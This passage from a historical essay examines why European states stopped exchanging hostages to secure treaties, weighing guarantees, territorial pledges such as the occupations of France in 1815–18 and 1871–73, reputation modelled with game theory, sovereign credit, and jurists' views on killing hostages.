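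A long list of guarantors may also be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose five powers guarantee a treaty and each independently has a 0.8 chance of being willing to act. If each must act whatever the rest do, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9 percent. But if none has to act unless all do, the chance is only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

Governments have argued over whether a collective guarantee binds each guarantor separately. In 1867, after the powers had placed Luxembourg's neutrality under a collective guarantee, British ministers told Parliament that Britain would not have to defend it alone. *Pacta Sunt Servanda or International Guarantee* argues that the 1839 guarantee of Belgium was collective too, because the treaty put its articles under the guarantee of the five monarchs without binding each one separately. Britain nevertheless went to war when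 Germany invaded Belgium in 1914. It had an interest in keeping a hostile power away from the Channel, and no such interest in Luxembourg.

It is also too optimistic to assume that guarantors decide independently. In 1740 several of them at once saw the same opportunity in an inexperienced heir with an empty treasury and a weak army.

### Land in place of people

A territorial pledge is land or a fortress that the creditor state occupies until the other side has kept its promise. It is the closest of these securities to a hostage, and Vattel treated the two as the same kind of contract. A state can pledge a town, free men as hostages, or jewels, which Poland once pledged to the rulers of Prussia. In each case the creditor holds something that belongs to the debtor and must return it once the debtor has kept its promise.

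Herrmann and Palmieri go further and say that territory generally replaced high-ranking hostages after the eighteenth century. Besides the German occupation of France in 1871, they mention the Swiss federal army after the civil war of 1847 and the Northern troops who stayed in the American South after 1865. Only the German occupation secured a treaty between states.

Unlike a hostage, land cannot fall ill, run away or refuse to go, as two of the French hostages did in 1576. Vattel held that if a hostage died, the giver did not have to send another unless the treaty required it. Land may also produce revenue, which the parties can count towards the interest on a debt. The main advantage is that the holder of a province does not have to do anything cruel when the other side breaks its promise. It only has to stay where it is, so q, the chance in the inequality that the giver really suffers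 the loss, is close to 1.

The disadvantage is that the holder may want to keep the land anyway. Friedman's rice seller was likewise tempted to keep a cash deposit, but would not have been tempted to keep the buyer's son. Vattel wrote that the holder of a pledged province must preserve it, leave its government alone as far as security allows, and return it as soon as the debt is paid. But he admitted that ambitious rulers find "a thousand pretences" for not returning it, and called it very imprudent to give such a pledge. In his own, milder example, the house of Savoy had mortgaged the Vaud, on Lake Geneva, to Bern and Fribourg and did not pay, so the two cantons occupied it. They still held it in his day, more than two hundred years later.

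A territorial pledge also puts many more people in the creditor's power than giving hostages does. Four noblemen went to Paris as hostages for Spain in 1598, while hundreds of thousands of people in an occupied province might have to live with foreign soldiers for a debt they had no part in making. Herrmann and Palmieri observe that the inhabitants of occupied territory saw themselves as hostages of the occupying army, and that others did too.

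Rulers used such pledges long before the nineteenth century. In 1585 the Dutch rebels against Spain handed Flushing and Brill to Elizabeth I as security for the cost of the troops she was sending them. James I returned the towns in 1616 for well under half of what the Dutch owed. After the peace of Westphalia, Sweden was to receive five million thalers to pay off its soldiers in Germany. The soldiers left in stages during 1650 as the money came in, and Sweden kept one fortress town, Vechta, until 1654.

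### The occupation of France, 1815 to 1818

The second Treaty of Paris, of 20 November 1815, followed Napoleon's return from Elba and his defeat at Waterloo. France had to pay the allies 700 million francs in equal instalments over five years. Up to 150,000 allied troops under the Duke of Wellington would meanwhile occupy fortresses and a strip of land along France's northern and eastern frontiers, for at most five years, with a review after three. The treaty left the French king's sovereignty intact.

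France also had to pay for the troops for as long as the occupation lasted, which gave it a reason to settle early. The families of the Württemberg hostages had been under similar pressure in the 1690s.

The allies also feared another revolution, and their army was in France partly to protect the restored monarchy. This made it harder to say when France had done enough, because whether a government is stable is a matter of judgment, unlike whether it has paid an instalment. A creditor that didn't want to leave could have used that uncertainty as a reason to stay.

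The allies left France early. In 1817 they withdrew 30,000 men, a fifth of the force. In the autumn of 1818 they met at Aix-la-Chapelle, and on 9 October they agreed to leave by 30 November, two years ahead of the limit. France still owed 265 million francs. It covered 100 million with government bonds and arranged to pay the rest through the banks Baring in London and Hope in Amsterdam. The allies gave up the land before they had all the money because they had come to think French credit was good enough.

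### The occupation of France, 1871 to 1873

Germany demanded about seven times as much after the war of 1870–71. The preliminary peace of 26 February 1871 set the indemnity at five billion francs, and the Treaty of Frankfurt, of 10 May, set the payment dates. France was to pay 1.5 billion during 1871, another half billion by 1 May 1872, and the last three billion, with interest at five percent, by 2 March 1874. German troops would leave one group of departments after another as France paid. The two governments revised the timetable several times, mostly because France could pay sooner than they had expected.

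| Date | Paid, in billions of francs (without interest) | Where German troops remained |
|---|---|---|
| May 1871 | 0 | Much of northern and eastern France |
| End of October 1871 | 1.5 | Six eastern departments and Belfort, with 50,000 men |
| November 1872 | At least 2.5 | Four departments and Belfort |
| Early August 1873 | 4.75 | Verdun and its surroundings |
| Mid-September 1873 | 5 | Nowhere |

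France raised the money mainly through two public loans. For the second, in July 1872, investors offered more than ten times what the government had asked for. France made the last payment on 5 September 1873, and the last German soldiers crossed the frontier on 16 September, almost six months before the original deadline.

Withdrawal in stages protects both sides. Suppose a state owes 5 billion and pledges five districts, each worth 1.2 billion to it. If the creditor holds all five until the end, then once the debtor has paid 4 billion, the creditor has land worth 6 billion as security for a debt of 1 billion. The creditor would be strongly tempted to find a pretext and stay. If each payment of 1 billion frees one district, the creditor at that point holds land worth only 1.2 billion. It never gains much by cheating, and if it takes a payment and stays anyway, the debtor loses no more than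 that payment.

The debtor still has a reason to keep paying, because each billion buys back something worth 1.2 billion. This is Schelling's method of small instalments. It suits a belt of departments, which can be returned in parts, better than a single fortress.

In practice, the value of the pledge matched the debt less closely. In August 1873 France owed 250 million francs, and a few more weeks of occupying Verdun were probably not worth that much to either government. By then Germany could rely on France's record of early payment, and its army could return across a frontier that the war had moved much closer to Paris.

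### Which of these came early enough?

Hostages were already unusual in European peace treaties when Henry IV asked for them in 1598, and Lesaffer finds that they became rarer still in the following century. The cause of the decline must therefore date from the late sixteenth century or earlier.

The oath fails this test because it was losing its force in the same period. The legal duty came rather late, since lawyers did not agree until around 1600 that treaties bind a king's successors, and Grotius published in 1625. The law of nations may have helped to keep the practice of giving hostages from coming back, but Vattel still described hostages as a normal security for a treaty in 1758.

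European rulers used guarantees before the Peace of Westphalia. In the Treaty of London of 1518, the main European rulers promised to act together against any of them who attacked another. Within four years France and Charles V were at war and England had joined Charles. Guarantees became much more common after 1648, when hostages were already rare. They were least dependable when a guarantor stood to gain from the breach, and France's conduct in 1748 suggests that governments knew this.

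The territorial pledge was available early enough to replace hostages, and it could secure a treaty without help from a third party. But it was also available in the fifteenth century, when rulers gave hostages freely, so its existence alone cannot explain why they stopped. Rulers may have come to use pledges more because larger permanent armies after about 1650 made it easier to garrison a foreign province for years, and a victor who could do that had less need of a noble hostage. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a treaty-by-treaty count of pledges and hostages. The two great occupations of France came long after 1748, so they can only show what served the same purpose as hostages later.

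Land is also a good security for a debt, as in 1815 and 1871, but it is less useful for securing the return of other land, which was the purpose of most hostages in peace treaties. A state that gives land as security for returning other land has simply arranged an exchange, and if both sides can hand over their territory at the same time, they need neither pledge nor hostage. In 1748 Cape Breton was too far away for a simultaneous exchange, and France gave up a very good pledge in the Low Countries and accepted two young peers as hostages instead.

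## Could a state's reputation replace a person held as security?

A party's reputation is what others expect it to do, based on what it has done before. A ruler who breaks one treaty may find it harder to get the next, so a ruler who expects to need many more treaties has something to lose even if he has handed over no town or son as security. Reputation can replace a hostage when that loss is larger than the gain from cheating. In early modern Europe, reputation came to work quite well as security for some states' debts, but less well for agreements about provinces and fortresses, which treaty hostages had mainly been used to secure.

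### What a breach costs when there is a next time

Game theorists study the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two rulers each choose whether to keep or break a promise to the other. If both keep their promises, each gets a payoff of 3 (R). If both break them, each gets 1 (P). If only one breaks his promise, he gets 5 (T) and the other gets less than 1. In a single round, each ruler does better by breaking his promise whatever the other does, so both break their promises and get 1.

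If they expect to meet again, each can adopt a strategy known as the grim trigger: keep faith until the other side is caught cheating, then never cooperate again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a ruler puts on the next round compared with this one, and let p be the chance that the other side detects a breach. Cheating brings an extra T − R = 2 at once. If the other side detects it, the cheat loses R − P = 2 in every later round, and those losses are worth 2 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or 2δ/(1 − δ), today. Keeping faith therefore pays when

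δp(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

With these payoffs, δ must be at least 1/(1 + p), which is 0.5 when the other side sees every breach and 0.8 when it sees one in four. If δ is just the chance of another round, a ruler must expect at least two rounds in total in the first case and at least five in the second.

Embassies and reputation worked better together than either did alone, because an ambassador's reports made a ruler who cheated more likely to lose future agreements. If an ambassador raises p from one quarter to one half, the lowest δ at which a ruler keeps his word falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. A ruler whose δ is 0.7 would cheat without an embassy but keep his word with one.

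Ambassadors could also prevent false alarms. Suppose that in each round, with probability f, one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated and stops cooperating. The future is then worth less even to honest rulers, and δ must be at least 1/(1 + p − 2f). With p at 0.5, raising f from 0 to 0.1 raises the minimum δ from 0.67 to 0.77. When the French minister disowned the governor of Canada in 1750, the British government had some reason not to treat the burning of Beaubassin as a decision by France.

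The condition has to hold for both sides. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) studies players who do not know how much weight the other puts on the future. Even a patient ruler may refuse to cooperate if he suspects that his partner is impatient, for instance because the partner is nearly bankrupt or losing a war.

Reputation also protects ordinary promises better than exceptional ones, because a larger gain from cheating is harder to deter. If the payoff from cheating, T, is 21 instead of 5, the extra gain from cheating is 18, and δ must be at least 0.9 even when every breach is visible. Francis I faced a choice of this kind over Burgundy.

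### A party that outlives its rulers

The weight δ depends on patience and on the chance of surviving to the next round. Suppose a round lasts five years, and a king values the next one at 0.9 of this one if he lives to see it. If his chance of living that long is 0.6, and he doesn't care what happens after his death, his δ is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. When the other side detects half of all breaches, he needs a δ of at least 0.67 to keep his promise, so he will cheat. An equally patient state that is sure to survive has a δ of 0.9 and will keep its promise.

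Most kings cared a good deal about their heirs, so the example is unfair to them. Once treaties also bound a king's successors, other rulers had better grounds for holding the crown responsible for its whole record.

Ministers and kings make a state's decisions, and a minister may hold office for only a few years. So the state's long life makes its promises safer only if someone in power today is worse off when its credit falls.

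Public borrowing is the clearest evidence on this, because interest rates reflect how much lenders trust a borrower. Until the sixteenth century, monarchs who borrowed directly could get only short-term loans, usually at very high rates. Edward III of England paid the Bardi, a family of Italian bankers, an effective rate of about 26 percent around 1330. A decade later he had to leave his kinsman the Earl of Derby in the Low Countries as a hostage to his creditors. By then, towns in that region had been borrowing for more than a century by selling annuities, which paid the buyer a yearly income for life or in perpetuity.

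*What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (Stasavage, 2015) compares the interest rates that 31 European states paid on long-term debt between 1250 and 1750. City-states paid on average about two percentage points less than the larger territorial states.

| Borrower | Date | Approximate interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1522 | 8.3% |
| Castile | Early sixteenth century | Nearly 10% |
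| Castile | 1598 | Over 6% |
| Genoa | 1598 | 3% |
| Dutch Republic | Early seventeenth century | 3% |

Comparing interest rates across dates can mislead, because returns on land were also falling and probably lowered public rates. The gap between Castile's and Genoa's rates in 1598 is better evidence.

The city-states' cheap credit fits the argument about lasting parties, because a city does not die, but the French and Castilian crowns were also expected to last. Stasavage prefers the explanation that the merchants who lent to city-states often sat on the councils that decided whether to repay them. When merchants held more than half the council seats, a city's interest rate was about 4.7 points lower than it otherwise would have been. After a revolt brought new men to power in Genoa in 1339, one of their first acts was to burn the official list of the state's creditors. Stasavage can't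 entirely rule out that a sudden economic crisis both drove merchants from office and raised interest rates, but the effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

France had a lasting crown, but merchants did not control its taxes. In 1576 the crown asked the Estates General, the national assembly, for new taxes so that it could keep paying its bondholders, most of whom lived in Paris. Deputies from the provinces refused because they saw no reason to send their money to Parisians. In the Dutch Republic, the people who bought the debt also ran the towns that controlled the taxes. They had the same interest in payment as the Württemberg hostages of the 1690s, but much more power to make it happen.

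A long-lived state therefore has more reputation to lose than a king does, but this deters a breach mainly when the people who would suffer from the loss can prevent the breach. Few large states had given such people that power by 1598, when Henry IV's demand for hostages was already old-fashioned. Strong public credit came too late to have started the decline of hostages, though it may have helped make it permanent.

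### Foreign lenders

A foreign lender has no seat on the council, so his position is closer to a treaty partner's. The political scientist Michael Tomz studied such loans across three centuries in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007). He first tests whether investors behaved as if they were judging reputations. He compares how they treated new and experienced borrowers, reads what financial experts wrote about those borrowers, and examines how investors judged payment in good times and in bad. He then tests whether governments repaid for other reasons, namely fear of gunboats, trade sanctions, or joint punishment by creditors.

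In Tomz's theory, investors try to work out what type of borrower they are dealing with. "Stalwarts" pay in good times and bad, "fair-weather" borrowers pay only in good times, and "lemons" may default even when they could easily pay. Suppose, to simplify, that each type always behaves this way and that investors think a new borrower is equally likely to be any of the three. If the borrower pays in a good year, investors can rule out a lemon, and the other two types remain equally likely. They learn nothing more from ten more payments in good years. If the borrower then pays through a depression, they know it is a stalwart. A borrower therefore changes its reputation by doing something investors did not expect. A known fair-weather borrower has little reputation to lose by defaulting in a depression.

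The same reasoning applies to treaties. Spain had little reason to hold on to the French towns in 1598, so Henry IV learned little from their return about whether Spain would keep a promise it wanted to break.

Tomz's evidence favours reputation. New borrowers got worse terms, which improved as they built up a record of repayment. Tomz finds little sign that gunboats, trade sanctions or collusion among creditors explain why governments paid. Gersovitz (2009), in *A Review of Michael Tomz's Reputation and International Cooperation*, summarises the book as arguing that debtors complied so that they could borrow again, and that military and trade sanctions mattered little.

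Some of the trust that investors seemed to place in states may have been trust in a few private banks. *Bonds and Brands* (Flandreau and Flores, 2009) argues that investors knew so little about foreign governments that they relied on the reputation of the bank selling the bonds, and paid more for bonds from a famous one. A leading bank had a strong reason to turn away a bad borrower because it expected to sell many more loans.

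Reputation is also weaker security from new parties, because they have no good record to protect. Diamond (1989), in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, shows that reputation may take time to start working, and that borrowers with short records are the most likely to need costly safeguards, such as strict loan conditions or monitoring by a bank. Hostages may have been a safeguard of this kind, which would help explain why France still accepted them from leaders in Casamance in 1861. This explanation fits the Six Nations less well, since they had been making treaties with colonial governments for generations before 1784. The large difference in power explains both cases at least as well.

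Lenders punish a default less severely than the grim trigger requires. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) examined all 54,881 loans and bonds that private foreign creditors provided to 120 developing and emerging economies since 1970. Governments in default could almost always still borrow, but the volume of new credit fell by more than half and stayed down for over a decade. If a government that breaks its promise loses only half the benefit of future cooperation, reputation can still secure the promise, but the government must be more patient. In the earlier example, δ must be at least 0.67 instead of 0.5, even when every breach is visible.

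Reputation is also well suited to securing debt, because everyone can see a missed payment, most governments expect to borrow again, and a single payment is usually small compared with the credit it protects. A state's failure to hand over a fortress is just as visible, but the state may value the fortress more than its next treaty.

### One reputation or several?

Reputation would be strong security if breaking one promise made everyone stop trusting a state's other promises. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that this seldom happens. States keep some kinds of agreement much more reliably than others, and their partners would be foolish to ignore the difference. If a teenager you have known for years builds you a bad website, you conclude that he is bad at programming, but you still let him look after your house.

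On their account, a breach should lower trust in another agreement only if the same kind of pressure affects both agreements and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. A recession, for example, can make it harder both to repay a loan and to keep tariffs low. A state that abandons a valuable alliance under pressure would presumably abandon a minor one too, but breaking a minor fishing treaty is little evidence that it would desert its main ally.

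The numbers depend heavily on how far distrust spreads. Suppose a state has five agreements with the payoffs used above and considers breaking one of them.

| Chance that others detect the breach | Lowest δ if it loses only that agreement | Lowest δ if it loses all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

If breaking one agreement leads others to distrust a ruler in all his dealings, even a fairly short-sighted ruler keeps his word. Brewster notes in *The Limits of Reputation on Compliance* that a strong enough concern for reputation could make it worthwhile to comply with almost any agreement. This makes the idea attractive, but it also makes it easy to credit reputation with compliance that had other causes.

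Downs and Jones also point out that real treaties never use anything like the grim trigger. Treaties can become unexpectedly hard to keep, so states prefer ones that punish an occasional lapse moderately to ones that collapse for good after a single lapse. A threat of permanent punishment would also be hard to believe, because after some years both sides would gain by starting again. Unlike established states, a new state has only one reputation, because it has hardly any record, so it must be careful with every promise.

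A state that breaks an agreement is sometimes punished in an unrelated area, but Downs and Jones think this is usually coercion rather than a loss of reputation. When a government threatens another state's trade over its human rights record, it does so because losing trade would hurt that state, not because it expects the state to cheat on trade.

Jonathan Mercer raises a more basic objection in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He doubts that a state can control its reputation at all. He defines reputation as a judgment of someone's character that others use to predict what that person will do. "My reputation is not something I can keep in my pocket," he writes, because it consists of what other people think, and they may disagree (quoted in Kampmann, Katz and Wenzel, *Recht zur Intervention*). Mercer draws on psychological research to argue that observers tend to attribute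 conduct they dislike to character and conduct they like to circumstances. For example, they tend to see an enemy who stands firm as stubborn by nature, but to assume that one who backs down had no choice.

Mercer's evidence concerns resolve in crises before the First World War, so it may not apply to the keeping of treaties. If it does, it is a problem for the idea that reputation replaced hostages. Rulers mostly asked for hostages at the end of a war, from an enemy. An enemy who kept the treaty would get little credit, because the other side would say he had been too weak to break it, but he would get the full blame for a breach.

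The investors Tomz studied reasoned differently from foreign ministers. They also took circumstances into account, but they thought better of a government that paid in hard times, whether or not they liked that government. They may have had more practice than foreign ministers and less hatred. They could also use market prices to correct their mistakes.

### What rulers meant by reputation

Early modern rulers talked about reputation constantly, and they meant something close to what we mean by it today. According to Kampmann and colleagues, the word covered a ruler's standing, credibility, reliability and faithfulness to treaties. Unlike honour, which a nobleman could have by birth, a reputation was acquired through actions and could be bad. In 1777 Pierre-Joseph Neyron, who taught the law of nations at Göttingen, warned that a ruler who broke treaties risked a reputation for being false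 and disloyal.

Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of Louis XIII of France, argued in his *Testament politique* that a great prince should risk his own person, and even the interest of his state, before breaking his word, because his reputation was his greatest strength. He also thought that in an alliance between unequal powers, the weaker was more likely to desert the stronger. A minor prince might be offered enough to prefer profit to honour, he reasoned, but no profit could make up for the reputation a great king would lose.

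He had a particular case in mind. The elector of Trier, a German prince, had been under French protection since 1632. Spanish troops captured him in March 1635, and France declared war on Spain in May. Richelieu privately would have preferred to wait, because he doubted that France was ready. But he and the king's other councillors agreed that France could not abandon a prince it had promised to protect. Their private discussions closely match the public declaration, which is good evidence that their concern for France's reputation was sincere. France also went to war because its Swedish allies had suffered a crushing defeat in Germany the year before, and it could not let the Habsburgs win there.

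A bad reputation also had practical effects. *The Barrier-Treaty Vindicated*, an English pamphlet from the last years of Louis XIV, claimed that no treaty could bind France and that Louis "breaks his Faith, before the Ink is dry". Kampmann and colleagues note that writers who took this view demanded stronger securities for treaties with him. Here distrust made the terms of agreements stricter without ending them, much as it did for a risky borrower. Those terms could include fortresses or, in an earlier century, hostages.

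### Treaty-breakers and their next treaties

Frederick II of Prussia kept finding allies after breaking a guarantee and abandoning an ally, which suggests that a single reputation did not govern all of a ruler's dealings. In 1740 he broke his father's guarantee to Maria Theresa. He then allied with France against her, but made a separate peace in 1742 and left France to fight on alone. France allied with him again in 1744, and he made another separate peace in 1745. Britain came to terms with him in January 1756 and paid him a subsidy of £670,000 a year from 1758.

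These governments knew Frederick's record. They dealt with him because he had a good army and, for the time being, the same enemies as they did, which is roughly what Downs and Jones would predict. Maria Theresa never trusted him again, and by 1757 he was fighting Austria, France and Russia at once. That war is weak evidence that his reputation hurt him, because she would have wanted Silesia back even if he had been honest.

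Frederick also treated his promises to lenders and to allies as separate, at least until it suited him to connect them. When he took Silesia, he also took over a debt to British investors. In 1752 he withheld payment to put pressure on Britain, whose ships had seized Prussian merchants' cargoes during the last war. The British government's lawyers replied that people lend to a prince on his honour, since no court can compel him to pay, so he may not seize the debt in a quarrel with their government. Frederick agreed to pay in 1756 as part of a settlement with Britain, because by then he wanted an ally more than he wanted the leverage.

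Britain's own record was mixed. In 1712, during the War of the Spanish Succession, its ministers secretly ordered their general not to fight the French while his allies were still in the field. The allies were furious, and one of them, the elector of Hanover, became King George I of Britain two years later. He dismissed the ministers responsible, and Parliament impeached the leading ones. By early 1717 Britain had new alliances with the emperor, the Dutch and even France. A state may therefore escape much of the blame for breaking its word if it can convincingly blame men who have lost power. This weakens the argument that states have more to lose than kings because they last longer, since a king could not escape blame by removing himself from power.

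Meanwhile, British credit kept improving. In the winter after Sussex and Cathcart came home from Paris, Henry Pelham persuaded the holders of most of the government's four percent debt to accept three and a half percent, falling to three in 1757. Many of them were Dutch investors, who could neither vote in Britain nor force it to pay. Yet just over a year earlier, France had refused to trust the same government's word about one fortress in Nova Scotia.

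Both judgments were reasonable. Britain expected to borrow again, probably soon, and many of the men who voted its taxes held its debt. It had no comparable reason to protect its reputation with France, since both governments half expected another war. In the model's terms, each put little weight on the next round of cooperation with the other, and Louisbourg was a large prize.

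## Did people come to think hostages wrong, or merely useless?

Embassies, guarantees, occupied land and reputation gave rulers something to rely on besides hostages. Rulers may also have stopped giving hostages because people came to think it wrong to hold one person for another's promise. Two other explanations have less to do with conscience. A nobleman may no longer have been able to stand for a nation, and modern states may have had no use for a custom based on rulers' honour.

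### The jurists on killing hostages

The jurists mostly argued about whether the holder could kill an innocent hostage after a treaty was broken. Grotius gave two answers in 1625, because he distinguished between what the law of nations left unpunished and what a person could do with a clear conscience. In his chapter *On the Right of Killing an Enemy in Lawful War*, he notes that "lawful" often means only that nobody will punish the act. Sparta allowed theft, for example, but thieves there were still guilty. Killing hostages was lawful in this sense, and he mentions that the Thessalians massacred 250 and the Romans killed 300.

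A later chapter, *The Right of Killing Enemies, in Just War, to be Tempered*, explains why this had once seemed acceptable. People used to believe that they owned their lives as they owned their property, and that they had passed this right to the state. The state could therefore pledge a hostage's life as it could pledge his land. Grotius held that God had kept the right to dispose of human life for himself, so nobody could pledge his own life, let alone someone else's. It therefore made no difference whether the hostage had volunteered, and the holder could kill him in good conscience only if the hostage had committed a capital crime. Gentili had drawn a similar line between guilty and innocent hostages in 1598.

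Grotius also had doubts about holding hostages at all. In *On the Public Faith, by Which War is Concluded* he calls their obligation "odious", because it restricts a person's liberty because of what somebody else does. He thought it was more fitting to detain things than people, which is a moral reason to prefer a fortress or jewels as security. But he accepted that a sovereign could give his subjects as hostages, as long as the state compensated them or their families.

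In 1758 Vattel wrote that a hostage pledged only his liberty, and that the old practice of killing hostages was an inhuman cruelty based on a mistake about who owns a life. If the treaty was broken, the hostage became a prisoner, and the holder had a right to keep him for good. Vattel hoped a generous prince would not use this right. The prince might even gain a useful subject, since a hostage whose ruler had abandoned him was free to change sides, as Philip of Cleves had done in 1488.

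Vattel did not think it wrong to give hostages. He held that a subject had to go if his sovereign named him as a hostage, at public expense. But he condemned rulers who gave hostages and then broke their word, because they wronged the hostages as well as the other side.

Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy supports a stronger objection. In 1785 he argued that we must never treat a person merely as a means, which could rule out detaining a hostage as well as killing one. This objection applies most clearly to the sons of Francis I, who were small boys and had no say. Lord Cathcart, who volunteered in 1748, could share the purpose he served. In 1795 Kant complained that rulers who hired out their troops to other states were using their subjects as things, and he could have said the same of rulers who gave hostages.

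These writings came too late to have started the decline. Hostages were already unusual in 1598, and Kant wrote almost forty years after the last British hostages came home. Rulers also seem to have stopped killing hostages before the jurists condemned the practice, since Valerius and Carl know of no hostage killed over a broken treaty in early modern Europe.

Harming hostages over a broken agreement may never have been common. Lau's *Hostage Diplomacy*, a study of how international law treats hostages, cites research that found no Roman hostage who suffered for a broken agreement. That research covers the later empire's dealings with Persia, so it doesn't contradict Grotius's account of 300 victims, who died centuries earlier.

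### What a ban on killing does to the guarantee

Even a ban that came late could have made hostages less useful. Let K be what the giver loses if the holder kills the hostage, D what the giver loses if the holder detains him indefinitely, and x the chance that the holder kills him after a breach. Suppose that a holder who does not kill the hostage always detains him. The giver then expects a breach to cost

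x × K + (1 − x) × D.

If everyone believes in a ban on killing, x is zero and only D is left. The table uses K = 300 and D = 120.

| Chance that the holder kills the hostage | Expected loss without a ban | Expected loss with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| One in four | 165 | 120 |
| One in twenty | 129 | 120 |

In the first case, a ruler who would gain 150 by breaking his promise keeps it if there is no ban and breaks it if there is one. In the second case, he breaks it either way. The early modern record suggests that x was usually low, so the jurists' ban removed little of the security hostages provided.

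Kind treatment probably weakened the guarantee more. Vattel was pleased that European nations in his day relied on a hostage's word of honour, and noted that the two peers of 1748 had lived in Paris more like ministers than hostages. If comfort reduces D from 120 to 30, the giver has much less to fear, even if the holder never lets the hostage go home. Vattel's generous prince, who might release the hostage after a breach, weakens the guarantee further. A ruler who sees an even chance of release expects to lose only half of D.

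On the other hand, a ruler who is sure that his hostage will live can risk sending someone more precious. Suppose that without a ban he sends a cousin, with K and D as in the table and a one-in-four chance of death, for an expected loss of 165. If with a ban he is willing to send his son, whose detention would be a loss of 200, the ban has made the guarantee stronger.

Lau takes up the legal scholar Shane Darcy's argument that a ban on killing hostages removes the point of taking them, because their usefulness depends on a threat of death or ill-treatment. This is true only where the giver can easily bear having the hostages detained. The leading families of Württemberg could not, and they paid France in the 1690s even though no one had threatened the hostages' lives.

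### Nobles and nations

Herrmann and Palmieri offer a constitutional explanation. They argue that under the old monarchies, sovereignty was divided among particular people, and both sides recognised the individual value of a great noble. From the end of the eighteenth century, sovereignty belonged to the citizens as a whole. Since citizens were in theory equal and interchangeable, no single person could stand for the nation. By the same logic, anyone could serve as a hostage, which made it easier to justify seizing people.

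Hostage-giving depended on people being unequal. In 1513 a Swiss army besieged Dijon, and the French commander, La Trémoille, bought it off with a treaty that promised 600,000 crowns and the French claim to Milan. Vattel recounts that La Trémoille also promised four of the city's most distinguished citizens as hostages, but handed over men of the lowest rank instead. The Swiss went home, and Louis XII, who would have lost almost nothing by abandoning those men, refused to ratify the treaty.

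But the explanation puts the change two centuries too late. The practice was fading while Europe was full of kings who claimed sovereignty for themselves, even though those kings had more power to send hostages than their predecessors. They were turning their great vassals into subjects, and Vattel says that a sovereign could compel a subject to go as a hostage but could not compel a vassal, who owed only the services attached to his land. Maximilian had roughly this problem at Bruges in 1488, when two German princes refused to go.

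Equal citizens can also be worth a great deal to their government. In 2011 Israel released 1,027 prisoners for one captured soldier, Gilad Shalit, who held no high rank or office. Herrmann and Palmieri themselves argue that modern kidnappers exploit the high value that Western societies place on each individual. H did not fall to zero when nations replaced kings, and it may have risen for ordinary people.

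The constitutional argument is more convincing as a reason nobody revived the practice. A government that answers to voters would find it very hard to order a citizen into foreign custody, and the British anger in 1748 shows this was becoming difficult even under a king.

### Honour and interest

Lau also draws on the political scientist Ariel Colonomos, who describes a shift from rulers' honour to the interests of impersonal states. Giving a hostage had been a gesture between rulers who shared a code of conduct. One duke of Normandy turned down hostages offered by a German king, and people admired the refusal because it showed trust without a pledge. From the twelfth century, written treaties began to set out what hostages owed. Under some of them, the hostages had to persuade their lord to make amends for a violation within a fixed time, or else pay a fine. In Colonomos's account, states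 began in the seventeenth century to deal with each other as equals under general rules that served their interests.

The long overlap between hostages and detailed written treaties is a problem for this account. Lau dates the first of these treaties to 1101, so rulers used both for more than six centuries. Honour also still mattered at the end, in 1748, when France insisted on peers as hostages and then trusted them to stay in Paris on their word.

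It is also unclear whether a decline of honour would make hostages less useful. As before, the guarantee works if the gain from breach, G, is less than (q − s) × H. An honourable holder is reluctant to punish an innocent person after a breach, which lowers q, but he also returns hostages once the giver has kept the treaty, which lowers s. The table uses G = 100 and H = 300.

| Holder | q | s | Expected cost of a breach, compared with performing | Does the promise hold? |
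|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honourable | 0.40 | 0.05 | 105 | Yes |
| Calculating, with little use for the hostage | 0.70 | 0.20 | 150 | Yes |
| Calculating, with a use for the hostage | 0.70 | 0.50 | 60 | No |

A calculating holder is therefore a problem mainly when he can profit from keeping the hostage. Vattel knew of several who did, even in the supposed age of honour. In 1518 Christian II of Denmark lay off Stockholm with a starving fleet. He offered peace, obtained food, and said he wished to come ashore. The Swedes sent him seven noblemen, including the future king Gustavus Vasa, as security for his safety, and he sailed away with them at the first fair wind. In the 1350s Duke Albert of Austria kept the hostages Zurich had given him, even after the city accepted an unfair ruling against it, because he had new demands.

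Grotius thought that once the promise hostages secured had been kept, their holder could sometimes detain them for another of their state's debts, as ordinary subjects rather than as hostages. Vattel was astonished that learned writers could teach this. He wrote that it would no longer be safe to give hostages if princes could find a new pretext for keeping them whenever they liked.

### Hostages taken by force

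All three explanations have to account for why governments went on holding innocent people for the conduct of others, and on a far larger scale. Governments now seized these hostages instead of receiving them under treaties. In July 1799, for instance, ten years after declaring that all men are born free and equal in rights, France passed a law requiring the authorities in rebellious districts to deport four hostages for each official, soldier or buyer of confiscated land whom the rebels murdered. Bonaparte repealed it in November, a few days after taking power.

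According to Herrmann and Palmieri, when Napoleon entered Vienna in 1809 he took several of the city's dignitaries hostage and sent them to France. In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, German forces made hostages travel with their military convoys to deter attacks, and the British copied the method on trains in the Boer War.

In April 1871 the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government, decreed that it could shoot hostages if the French government at Versailles executed the Commune's prisoners or supporters. It held 74 hostages, many of them clergy. On 24 May, as government troops retook the city, the Commune shot six of them, including the archbishop of Paris.

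These captors did not treat people as interchangeable, as the constitutional explanation would lead us to expect. The law of 1799 targeted nobles and the relatives of émigrés, Bonaparte picked dignitaries, and the Commune held an archbishop. In the Second World War, occupying armies came much closer to treating anyone as a possible hostage. In Serbia in 1941, after partisans attacked German troops at Topola, the German army shot 100 people for each soldier killed. In March 1944, after a bomb killed 33 German policemen, German forces in Rome shot 335 men and boys in the Ardeatine caves.

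Attacks on German forces continued even though the threat to kill hostages was credible and many people were at risk. A king who gave a hostage could decide whether to keep his promise, and he usually cared about the hostage. The partisans had promised nothing, might not know the people who would die, and could even gain recruits from anger at the killings. The captors treated the hostages as sharing responsibility for the attacks, but the hostages had no control over the attackers.

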